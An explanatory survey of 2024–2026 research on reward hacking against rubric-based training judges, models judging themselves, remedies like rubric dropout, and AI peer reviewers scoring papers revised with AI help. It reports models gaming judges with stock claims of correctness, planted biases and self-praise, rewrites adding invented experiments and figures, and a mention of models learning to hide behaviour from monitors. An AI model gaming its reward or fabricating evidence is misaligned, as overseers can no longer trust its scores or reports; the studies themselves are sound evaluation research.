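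*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the training formula also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) examined how much additional comparison data would help. They trained graders on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, had each grader choose among up to 8,192 drafts, and recorded the highest true gain each achieved.

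The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as the theory predicts for picking the best of many normally distributed options from limited information. This growth is very slow. If the gain were proportional to that quantity, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by about 40%. For the smallest grader, a plain logarithm fits almost as well (0.990 of the variance explained, against 0.992), so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow.

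### Training against a checklist

Many developers now train models by reinforcement learning with a judge and a rubric instead of a reward model. The model writes several answers to each prompt, the judge (called the training judge) scores them, and a program adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. After a few hundred rounds, a habit that was rare at the start can appear in most answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when the scores rise without the work getting better.

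Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Scale AI in May 2026, measured how much of the gain in score was real. Each prompt had its own list of criteria with weights $w_k$. The training judge decided whether each criterion was true of the answer ($g_k = 1$) or not ($g_k = 0$), and the answer's reward was

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

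The rubrics in the study had no negative weights, which are for things an answer should avoid, so the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. If the weights add up to 10, an answer that meets only the criteria worth 5 and 2 gets 0.7.

The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each subject, one run used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. To check the judges' scores, three much more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics. The scores from this held-out reference panel were not used in training.

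Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. Their exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training (medicine, science) | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
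|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 76% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. The exploitation rate is much higher because it covers only newly credited criteria, and training reinforces whatever the judge credits. Larger writer models, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, produced nearly the same rates with the weak judge.

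Part of the rise from 39% to 65% may have occurred without the judge making mistakes any faster, because once a model stops improving, nearly all of its new credits will be mistakes by the judge. But the weak judge's total score kept climbing while the panel's levelled off, so false credits were also accumulating. On HealthBench, a medical test whose rubrics physicians wrote, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

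Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they count a false credit only if all three panel members reject it. But the rates are lower bounds only if the panel is right. Its members agreed with human experts about as well as human graders agree with each other, so all three could still wrongly reject some criteria. The study also did only one training run for each combination of judge and subject.

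### How the judges were fooled

The researchers sorted all 53,447 false credits by cause and found three types of similar size.

- In 36% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the judge settled for some of them. If an answer has to name a drug and its dose, for example, the judge may give credit for the drug alone.
- In 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated. An answer that doesn't mention antibiotics might get credit for explaining why the patient doesn't need them.
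- In 29%, the judge accepted a loose match. A criterion might ask for bacterial pneumonia, and the answer might discuss lung infections in general.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of reasons for them was almost the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the failures are built into checking answers against a rubric. The similarity could also arise because both training judges come from OpenAI and may share habits, or because a single model, GPT-5.4, described the reason for every failure, which could make the failures look more alike than they were.

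### A warning sign inside the model

A panel of three leading models is expensive to run throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also tested a signal that needs no outside grader, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the trained model's instructions, let it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and then measured how probable the model finds those answers with the rubric and without it:

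$$\Delta = \text{average}\left[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt, rubric})\right]$$

The logarithms are averages per token (a word or part of a word), so long answers don't dominate. The gap is normally negative, because answers written for the rubric are more likely when the model is given the rubric. If the gap moves towards zero, the model has started to write without the rubric the way it would write with it.

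Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or just before the end of every run, so a developer watching only that score would have seen no reason to stop. The correlations are weaker evidence than the matching peaks, because two curves that both rise and then flatten will correlate strongly whatever the cause. However, the matching peaks come from only a few runs.

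The gap compares the model with its own attempt to follow the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric. The gap kept narrowing until the end of both runs with the strong judge, and those runs also had a problem.

### What a better judge can't fix

In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged the answers as a whole without the rubric.

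On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality still fell less with the strong judge than with the weak one, by 0.95 points rather than 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science.

The rubrics explain much of this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9% to being correct or leaving something out. During training, satisfaction of the first kind of criterion rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew much longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Listing the facts a good answer mentions is easier than listing every way an answer could mislead, so even a judge that applies such a list perfectly will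 reward an answer for adding material.

This evidence is correlational, since nobody retrained the model with a balanced rubric to see if the damage disappeared. The verdicts without a rubric also came from language models, which may have disliked long answers more than patients or doctors would. But all three panel members agreed on the direction. The rising HealthBench scores from the same run don't contradict them, because HealthBench also gives 76% of its weight to things an answer should contain.

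Rubrics can also contain mistakes. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, had eleven models write rubrics for 150 questions that the supplied documents couldn't answer. Another model then read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. A rubric from Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the reasoning that a lack of trials meant zero probability. An answer that claimed 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that the documents gave no probability scored 36.

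A dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one on 8% to 26% of the questions, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. On 45 harder questions, rubrics based on a verified list of permitted and prohibited claims were never exploited. But the design made that result likely, because the same list determined which answers counted as dishonest.

Even the 8% to 26% range depends on the verifier, which decides whether an answer is dishonest. Qin and colleagues tested one model's rubrics on the harder questions, keeping the answers and scores fixed and changing only the verifier's set-up. The exploitation rate rose from 33% to 76% with one alternative set-up and to 67% with another. Claude Opus 5 wrote the least exploitable rubrics, but it also wrote the attacking answers and served as the original verifier, so its 8% is the least independent of the eleven results.

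Nobody trained a model on these rubrics, so the study shows what a determined writer could exploit rather than what a model would learn to exploit during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing such defects before training begins, arguing that most other remedies act only during training.

### Planting a bias on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues addressed this by adding a known bias. They used two copies of a judge. One scored each answer normally, and the other checked only for a chosen feature, which earned a bonus of 0.5. They trained the model on the total and tracked the two parts separately.

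The experiments covered four features (particular words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself and a set format) on two prompt sets, one for instruction following and one for health. In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to get the bonus while the normal score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the feature may have been too rare for the model to discover by chance.

The exploitation began between step 68 and step 478, depending on how the feature related to good work early in training. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio, which is 1 if the feature is equally common in good and bad answers and below 1 if it is more common in bad ones. On the instruction prompts, exploitation began at step 116 for the favoured words (ratio 1.09), step 301 for the format (0.86) and step 478 for self-praise (0.53). The three cases on the health prompts followed the same order.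 Six cases are few, but the pattern makes sense, because when a feature tends to come with bad answers, the model loses normal marks for using it until it learns to combine the feature with good ones.

Training with a bonus for self-praise also lowered the model's scores on other tests. After training on the health prompts, its HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 without the bonus but fell to 36.1 with it. On a test of following instructions, its score rose from 31.7 to 33.3 without the bonus and fell to 23.7 with it.

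On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the same self-praising model scored 10.5, while the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge gives higher scores for some of the same habits. If so, a developer who used that test as an independent check would have approved the worse model.

A planted bonus is simpler than a real judge's preferences, and the "normal" score came from a judge with its own biases. The study is strong evidence that training can find and amplify a bias, but it doesn't show how often real judges' biases are large enough to matter.

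A judge's accuracy before training does not show how reliable its scores will be once a model is trained on them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), a model exploited the more accurate of two related judges in more runs, and only on hard problems. Training a model on the verdict of a monitor, a second model that watches it for forbidden behaviour, can also teach the watched model to hide what the monitor looks for.

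### A model trained on its own verdict

The most extreme way to share a review process is for the model in training to be its own judge. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tried this on school mathematics problems in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. Qwen3 4B solved a problem and was then given its solution with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Training therefore changed the model as both writer and judge, and it had access to the correct answer in neither role.

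Training the model on its own verdicts worked well at first. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers. The verdicts were useful because a model can evidently recognise many correct solutions that it doesn't yet produce reliably.

As the researchers kept training, the reward continued to rise but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to write whatever made the judge output "Yes", and its solutions turned into stock claims of correctness or repetitions of the final answer.

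Adding other judges did not prevent this. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the model's verdict with those of three unrelated models that did not change during training. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed, because the model found phrases that most of the four judges accepted. Training moved the answers towards errors the judges shared, which averaging can't remove.

Giving the judge a few correct answers helped far more. In another run, the judge had the correct answers to 10% of the problems, and accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, accuracy fell slightly.

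One possible reason so few true answers are enough is that the reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability of "Yes", so a confident "No" lowers it sharply. Suppose an empty phrase raises that probability from 0.95 to 0.999 when the judge can't see the right answer, and lowers it to 0.001 when the judge can see that the solution is wrong. If the judge can see the answer to one problem in 100, the phrase gains 0.05 on each of the other 99, about 5.0 in total, but loses 6.9 on that one, so it lowers the total reward. A judge that gave one point for "Yes" and none for "No" might need many more true answers.

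The result also comes from a small model and from problems whose answer is a single number. An essay has no correct answer to show the judge. The nearest equivalent would be trusted human scores for some of the essays, and none of these studies tested how many it would take.

### Hiding part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make a rubric harder to exploit without extra labels. If the reward always uses every criterion, a model can learn a trick for each one. Their method therefore removes a random part of each rubric at every training step and computes the reward from the remaining criteria. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria in that step, so the comparison stays fair. Final tests use the full rubric.

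On average, this leaves each criterion's relative importance unchanged, but it adds noise, mostly for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. An answer that is better in many ways will beat the others whichever criteria remain, while one that relies on a trick will win only when the program keeps the criterion the trick exploits. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition rather than a proven explanation.

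Researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs about 20 times as much, graded answers from a separate test. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. A constant difference in severity between the judges can't explain why one score fell while the other rose.

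The table shows Claude's scores, averaged over steps 400 to 600, next to the highest score that each model reached without dropout.

| Model and subject | Peak without dropout | Late score without dropout | Late score, 30% dropped | Late score, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
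| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout did better in eleven of the twelve comparisons and tied in one. Each setting was run only once, so a one-point difference could be luck, but the consistent direction is hard to explain by luck. In a separate test of the largest model on medicine, dropping 20% to 50% of the criteria matched or beat the ordinary method, and dropping 60% did slightly worse, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left. A method that gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most also did worse than the ordinary method.

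Rubrics often repeat a criterion in different words, which weakens the effect of dropping criteria at random. If three criteria reward the same habit and the program drops half of all criteria at random, it drops all three only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a group, which removes the habit's reward 50% of the time. This improved Claude's scores further for every model size and subject.

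Dropout reduces the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped, about a quarter less. Dropout also has no obvious effect on errors the judge makes on every criterion. If the judge accepts vague statements throughout the rubric, it will accept them on any half of the criteria too.

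Stopping training at the peak would have helped more than dropout. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter science model scored 67.5 around step 200, about ten points above its late score with dropout. But the score from GPT-4o-mini was still rising then, so the developer would have needed Claude's grades to know when to stop.

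## Can AI reviewers still judge papers that were revised with AI reviews?

Researchers can revise a paper on a chatbot's advice, as the student did with the essay. If a conference reviewer later uses the same chatbot, or a similar one, to evaluate the paper, the author has already revised it to suit that chatbot's preferences.

### How common are AI reviews?

ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews. The detection company Pangram labelled 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews for the 2026 conference (21%) as fully AI-generated. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, checked these labels against complaints from authors. They found 58 cases in which authors accused a particular review of being AI-written, and Pangram had flagged 50 of them. The labels are therefore informative, but this check is weak evidence about false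 alarms, because authors mostly accuse reviews that look artificial. For false alarms, Baumann and colleagues cite earlier work that found almost none among ICLR reviews from 2022.

Partial use of language models is harder to measure. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) used word frequencies to estimate how much of a text came from a language model, and called a text AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. At ICLR 2025, only 3% of papers passed that threshold, compared with about 27% of reviews and 49% of meta-reviews, in which a senior researcher sums up the reviews and recommends a decision.

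Some conferences now provide AI reviews themselves. AAAI, another large AI conference, supplied them alongside the human reviews in 2026. According to Baumann and colleagues, survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including detecting technical errors, but thought them more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) point out that such ratings don't show whether AI reviews reach the same judgments as human ones.

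Bans on AI help in reviewing are hard to enforce. ICML 2026 allowed reviewers to use AI for some papers and banned it for others. The organisers flagged about 1% of all reviews for breaking a ban the reviewers had agreed to, and then rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, without further review.

### What do AI reviewers agree on?

Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers, then compared the models' scores with each other and with the human reviewers' scores.

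| Pair of reviewers | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and Claude | 0.49 |
| An AI reviewer and a human reviewer | 0.15 |
| Two human reviewers, same 60 papers | 0.14 |
| Two human reviewers, all ICLR 2026 papers | 0.18 |

AI reviewers' scores correlated with human reviewers' scores at 0.15, and two human reviewers correlated at 0.14, so an AI review predicted a human reviewer's score about as well as another human review did. The correlation of 0.49 between AI reviewers is more unusual, because it means they had something in common that they mostly did not share with people.

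A standard correction for noise gives a rough idea of how much. It estimates the correlation between what the AI reviewers agree on and what the human reviewers agree on:

$$\frac{r_{\text{AI, human}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{AI, AI}} \times r_{\text{human, human}}}} = \frac{0.15}{\sqrt{0.49 \times 0.14}} \approx 0.57$$

On this estimate, about a third (0.57 squared) of the variation in the AI reviewers' common opinion matches the human reviewers' common opinion. The rest could be a bias the AI reviewers share or something real about the papers that people overlook. With the ICLR-wide figure of 0.18 for human reviewers, the share drops to a quarter. Either way, 60 papers are too few for a precise answer.

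The AI reviewers also gave much higher scores than people did. GPT-5.1 averaged 7.3 out of 10 and Claude 6.1, compared with 4.3 for people. On a different set of papers, Hatzel and colleagues compared AI scores on a five-point scale with the average human score. Six models, each averaged over five sets of instructions, were off by 0.74 to 1.10 points, while giving every paper 2.5 would have been off by 0.68.

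AI reviewers also tend to write similar reviews. Baumann and colleagues measured this with text embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program can compare wording and content. In their experiment, reviews of different papers had a similarity of 0.65 for GPT-5.1, 0.55 for Claude and 0.47 for people. Every AI review in the experiment followed the same instructions, which probably caused much of the sameness, since the AI-written reviews that people submitted to ICLR had a similarity of only 0.49.

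### Do AI scores predict acceptance?

Baumann and colleagues also compared the two kinds of review by how well their scores predicted ICLR's decisions. On 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, the average human score predicted acceptance better than the average AI score, with an AUC of 0.82 compared with 0.71. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

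Some of this gap exists because papers typically had more human reviews than AI reviews, and averaging more reviews removes more noise. Among papers with at least two of each, the figures are 0.80 and 0.75.

The comparison also favours human reviewers because the area chairs who made the decisions had read the reviews and may have ignored any they recognised as AI-written. If they ignored a review, its score would predict the decision badly even if the score was right. Combining all the scores gave 0.88, which could mean that the AI reviews added information or only that the chairs took them into account.

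Sharma and colleagues found a smaller gap for reviews that people had written with AI help. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, 74% of AI-assisted reviews agreed with the final decision, compared with 78% of other reviews. When an AI-assisted review of a borderline paper disagreed with the decision, the reviewer had nearly always favoured a paper that the conference rejected.

### One automated rewrite

Baumann and colleagues tested whether authors could game AI reviewers. They gave a language model each of the 60 papers along with its AI review, and the model rewrote the paper in a single pass, at a cost of about 25 cents. The model couldn't run new experiments, and nobody corrected the rewrite before the AI reviewers scored it. They tried all 24 combinations of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three AI reviewers. On average, the score rose by 0.45 points out of 10.

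Both rewriting models came from OpenAI, and OpenAI's reviewer models tended to raise scores by more than Claude did, which is what self-preference would produce. But Claude also raised more scores than it lowered, so the preference for the rewrites was not limited to OpenAI's models.

Whether this counts as gaming depends on what changed in the papers. On average, a rewrite added 52 hedging words, such as "may", and removed 29. It also added more emphatic words, such as "robust", than it removed. The researchers examined five papers whose scores had risen by at least one point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but two of the papers got worse. One gained an experiment that never took place, with invented accuracy figures, and the other gained a theorem without a proof.

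Other edits may have improved the papers. The model was instructed to answer the reviewer's criticisms, and clearer explanations are a real improvement. One rewrite added a section on societal impact to a paper about undetectable deepfakes, and the researchers admit that this wasn't a bad idea. No people graded the two versions blind, so the 0.45 points could be partly gaming and partly improvement.

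The rewritten papers also became more alike. The similarity between the openings of different papers rose from 0.50 to 0.53. If many authors rewrote their papers this way, a reviewer would have less information for comparing them.

### Ten rounds of smaller edits

Hatzel and colleagues tested a longer review loop on 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system that several language-technology conferences share. About a third of the papers had been rejected. In each of ten rounds, the model Qwen 3.6 35B reviewed the paper and then proposed an edit in response. The same model also checked whether the edit was of a permitted type.

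The researchers compared three sets of editing instructions. The cosmetic instructions allowed Qwen only to reword, clarify and reorganise. The default instructions resembled those of Baumann and colleagues but left out demands for substantive changes. The dishonest instructions allowed Qwen to make up evidence. Qwen also reviewed the unedited papers again as a control.

| Type of edit | Score rose | Score unchanged | Score fell | Rises minus falls |
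|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 27% | 45% | 28% | −1 |
| Default | 31% | 44% | 25% | +5 |
| Dishonest | 36% | 36% | 28% | +7 |
| Cosmetic | 36% | 42% | 22% | +14 |

The paper's abstract reports higher scores for 36% of papers, but 27% of scores also rose in the control, where the papers were unchanged, because Qwen's scores vary from one reading to the next. In a separate test with the same reviewing instructions, Qwen scored each paper three times and gave differing scores to 79% of them.

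Cosmetic edits had the clearest effect. The effect was statistically significant for both accepted and rejected papers, but it was small, at 0.20 standard deviations overall and 0.32 for rejected papers. It might still help an author whose paper is near the acceptance threshold.

Default edits had an even smaller effect, which did not meet the study's strict standard for significance (p = 0.012, with a threshold of 0.001). Similar instructions produced a gain of 0.45 points in the other experiment, which may be because OpenAI's models rewrote the whole text, while Qwen made at most ten separate edits to a paper.

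Dishonest edits clearly raised scores only for rejected papers, where 40% of scores rose and 23% fell. The researchers had expected dishonesty to raise scores more. Qwen mostly added descriptions of experiments that nobody had run, and seldom invented better numbers. The researchers suggest that its safety training may have restrained it, or that the new passages contradicted the rest of the paper. Contradictions would be consistent with the table, in which dishonest edits raised more scores than the control did but lowered just as many.

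Clarifying and reorganising a paper can make it better, so even the cosmetic result doesn't prove gaming. Because only Qwen scored the edited papers, the experiment doesn't show whether another AI reviewer or a person would have raised the score.

### A simulated cycle of rejection and resubmission

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated what happens when authors keep resubmitting. They collected 100 human-written ICLR papers and had DeepSeek models write 100 more on the same topics. To save time, the researchers had the models predict experimental results instead of running the experiments, so the findings in these papers were fictional. A panel of AI reviewers, also built on a DeepSeek model, accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones.

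A DeepSeek model then revised rejected papers based on the panel's reviews. Average scores rose above the pass mark of 6, from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 AI-written papers and from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 human-written ones.

Some of these papers had scored low through bad luck and would probably have scored higher on a second reading even without changes. The reported comparison includes no unrevised papers, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from this. *Review Arcade* included a control for this purpose.

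Repeated attempts make luck even more important. A paper that had a 40% chance of passing each time and never improved would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of passing at least once in five attempts. In the simulation, all the AI-written papers had passed after two revisions, while 5% of the human-written papers had still not passed after five.

Li and colleagues also had human annotators check the revisions of the 22 AI-written papers. Of 174 criticisms that editing the text could address, the annotators found improvements on 81, or 47%. This is some evidence that revision with AI reviews helps. But the annotators worked from the AI panel's list of criticisms, so they measured how well the revisions addressed those criticisms. They didn't grade the papers as a whole, so a revision that fixed one paragraph and spoiled another would still have counted as an improvement.

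In another check, annotators compared 15 AI-written papers with human-written ones on the same topics. The panel had given the AI-written papers an average score of 6.5 and the human-written ones 5.68, but the annotators preferred the human-written paper in 57% of cases and the AI-written one in 33%. The researchers had chosen the pairs with the largest score differences, where the panel was most likely to be wrong, so the result doesn't show how often the panel was wrong in general.

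A test of style gives better evidence of bias. A language model polished the wording of human-written papers without changing their content. Polishing 40% of the text raised the panel's average score from 5.69 to 5.94, and scores generally rose with the amount of polishing.

### Do AI reviewers favour AI-assisted papers?

If AI reviewers reward AI-like wording, AI-assisted papers should do especially well when the reviewer also used AI. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, that seemed to happen. Sharma and colleagues report these average ratings:

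| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper with little or no detected AI text | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

Both AI-assisted papers and other papers scored higher in AI-assisted reviews, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. Controlling for research area hardly changed this difference.

However, the four averages come from different sets of papers. The researchers therefore compared the ratings within each of the 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review. The extra bonus for AI-assisted papers shrank to 0.10 points, which could be chance (p = 0.058).

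Their explanation is that AI-assisted reviewers are lenient towards weak papers in general, and that weak papers are more often AI-assisted. Among papers that a separate human reviewer had rated 3 or lower, 6.2% were AI-assisted, compared with 2.2% of those rated 8 or higher.

Reviews that GPT-4o wrote without human help show how leniency can look like favouritism. Nearly all its ratings for ICLR 2025 papers were between 6 and 7. A reviewer that gave every paper 6.5 would favour neither group, but compared with the human ratings in the table it would overrate AI-assisted papers by 2.35 points and other papers by 1.38, an apparent favouritism of 0.97 points. GPT-4o's apparent favouritism was 0.63 points, and it disappeared among accepted papers, where human reviewers rate the two groups about equally.

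Reviewers who use AI to write their reviews seem to avoid most of this leniency. For papers without much AI text, GPT-4o's ratings were 1.6 points higher than human ratings, while AI-assisted reviewers' ratings were only about 0.24 points higher. Many of these reviewers may have formed their own opinion first and used AI only to write it up.

AI reviewers may still slightly favour AI-assisted papers. One of the analyses still found an extra bonus of about 0.5 points for papers of middling quality. The comparison within papers found no significant bonus for this group, but it could easily have missed one because the two middle groups had only 66 and 65 AI-assisted papers. AiraXiv, a separate project, also found no favouritism towards AI-written papers.

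*LLM-REVal* found a much larger advantage, but for papers written entirely by a model. The ICLR papers were mostly the work of people who had some help with the text. Neither study identifies authors who asked an AI for a review and then revised the paper in their own words, although such a paper could also suit an AI reviewer's preferences.

### When a second AI reviewer agrees

*AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, September 2026) makes a better case that AI reviewers can guide revision. The researchers built a system that takes a paper, its code and a review, runs new experiments and then updates the text. They ran it for five rounds on 30 ICLR papers, 25 of which the conference had rejected. After each round, an AI reviewer with no memory of earlier versions scored the paper and wrote the criticisms for the next round.

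This reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the best revision of each paper. Since it had also guided the revisions, the researchers added a second AI grader, Stanford Reviewer, that had not. Its scores rose from 5.50 to 6.15. The researchers conclude that the system produced "genuine gains in paper quality" and did not just adapt to one reviewer.

Stanford Reviewer's agreement is good evidence that the revisions did more than match preferences specific to the first reviewer. But its scores would also rise if the papers had only moved towards preferences that both AI reviewers share, without getting better.

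AI reviewers could realistically share a taste. In the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, AI reviewers from two companies raised their scores for papers that had gained no new experiments. The results for the experiment's 60 papers also suggest that most of what two AI reviewers agree on isn't what human reviewers agree on. Stanford Reviewer may differ more from the first reviewer than Claude does from GPT-5.1, but its separate name and developer don't establish that.

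The size of the gain is also uncertain. If each reviewer's figure uses the revision that reviewer scored highest, luck inflates both figures. If five revisions were equally good and noise gave their scores a standard deviation of 0.4 points, picking the highest score would add about 0.47 points. Luck could account for part of the 0.65 points, but not for the tendency of Stanford Reviewer's scores to rise from round to round.

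Vats and colleagues also had the system revise the papers without reviews, following the same general instructions in every round, and the papers improved less. But only the first reviewer scored these versions. Its criticisms had guided the other revisions, so it might have scored those higher either because they were better or because they addressed its criticisms. The comparison would have been fairer if Stanford Reviewer had scored both groups.

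The kinds of weaknesses the system fixed are better evidence of improvement than the totals. It resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 concerning the idea itself. If the reviewer had been responding only to polish, more of the complaints about novelty would probably have disappeared. The system also ran real experiments, at a cost of about $65 per paper. Many of the papers probably improved, but the AI scores don't show by how much, or whether a human committee would now accept them.

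### What would blind human grading add?

Human reviewers who don't know which version they are reading could test whether the revisions appeal only to a taste that AI reviewers share. Each person should read only one version of a given paper, because someone who sees both can often guess which came later. The revisions have probably moved towards that shared taste if only the AI scores rise, but if human scores also rise, the improvement doesn't depend on what AI reviewers like.

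Because human reviewers agree so little, each version needs several of them. Human ratings of ICLR papers have a standard deviation of about 1.74 points, and the correlation of 0.18 between reviewers suggests that 82% of the variance is specific to one review. That leaves a variance of 0.82 × 1.74², or about 2.5, for each review. With $N$ papers and $k$ reviewers per version, the standard error of the average gain is

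$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 2.5}{N \times k}}$$

For the 30 papers in *AppliedScientist* and three reviewers per version, this is about 0.24 points. If the true gain were 0.65 points, the study would detect it about four times in five. The study would need 180 reviews, compared with the 75,800 that ICLR collected in 2026. Detecting a gain half as large with the same reliability would take four times as many reviews.

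NeurIPS 2026 is running a related experiment. It randomly assigns reviewers to work alone or with one of two forms of AI help, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which reviewers had help. This should show whether AI help improves reviews, but not whether papers get better when authors follow AI reviews.

Human reviewers share some biases with AI reviewers. They may also like confident, tidy prose, and they can't tell from the text alone that an experiment never happened. The invented accuracy figures in one of the rewritten ICLR papers might have impressed a human reviewer too, so someone would also have to check the new results against the code and data.

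## When does a model grade its own work too leniently?

The AI reviewer in *AppliedScientist* scored each revised paper with no memory of earlier versions. The student's chatbot still had its own advice in the conversation when it raised the essay's mark from 74 to 88. It may have been lenient because of the shared conversation, because the same model had suggested the changes, or because the essay now looked partly like its own work. Experiments can separate these causes by changing one at a time.

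### Five rounds of essay editing

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had one model play both author and judge, starting with 23 college application essays written by people. In each round, the judge scored the current essay from 1 to 10, overall and for grammar, depth, detail and style, and suggested changes. The author then rewrote the essay. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, counting the original. GPT-3.5 played both roles in one set of runs and GPT-4 in another.

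Three people with humanities backgrounds also graded each version, using the same rubric. Nobody saw more than one version from the same series. A fresh copy of the judge also graded every version, without seeing the conversation or influencing the edits.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. No training took place, so the gap came entirely from the rounds of feedback and rewriting.

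A fresh copy of the judge model gave scores close to the human ones. The copy had the same preferences as the judge, so those preferences alone can't explain the judge's inflated scores, and something in the conversation must have contributed.

Pan and colleagues also varied whether the author and the judge each saw the last round of the conversation or the last three, with 23 series of essays in each of the four combinations. When both saw the same rounds, the judge's scores were clearly higher than the human scores, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one saw more rounds than the other, the gap was not statistically significant. The amount of text can't explain this, because the gap was clear when both saw only one round but not when one of them saw three.

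This second result is harder to interpret. A judge that sees its own advice followed might expect the essay to have improved, but the judge saw at least one earlier round in all four combinations. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. There may also have been a gap in every combination, with 23 essays too few to detect it in some. The comparison with the fresh copy is firmer evidence that the conversation matters.

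GPT-4 showed less of the problem. Its scores were still higher than the human scores, but those also rose in later rounds. Both models are now several generations old, and nobody appears to have published a replication with models from 2025 or 2026.

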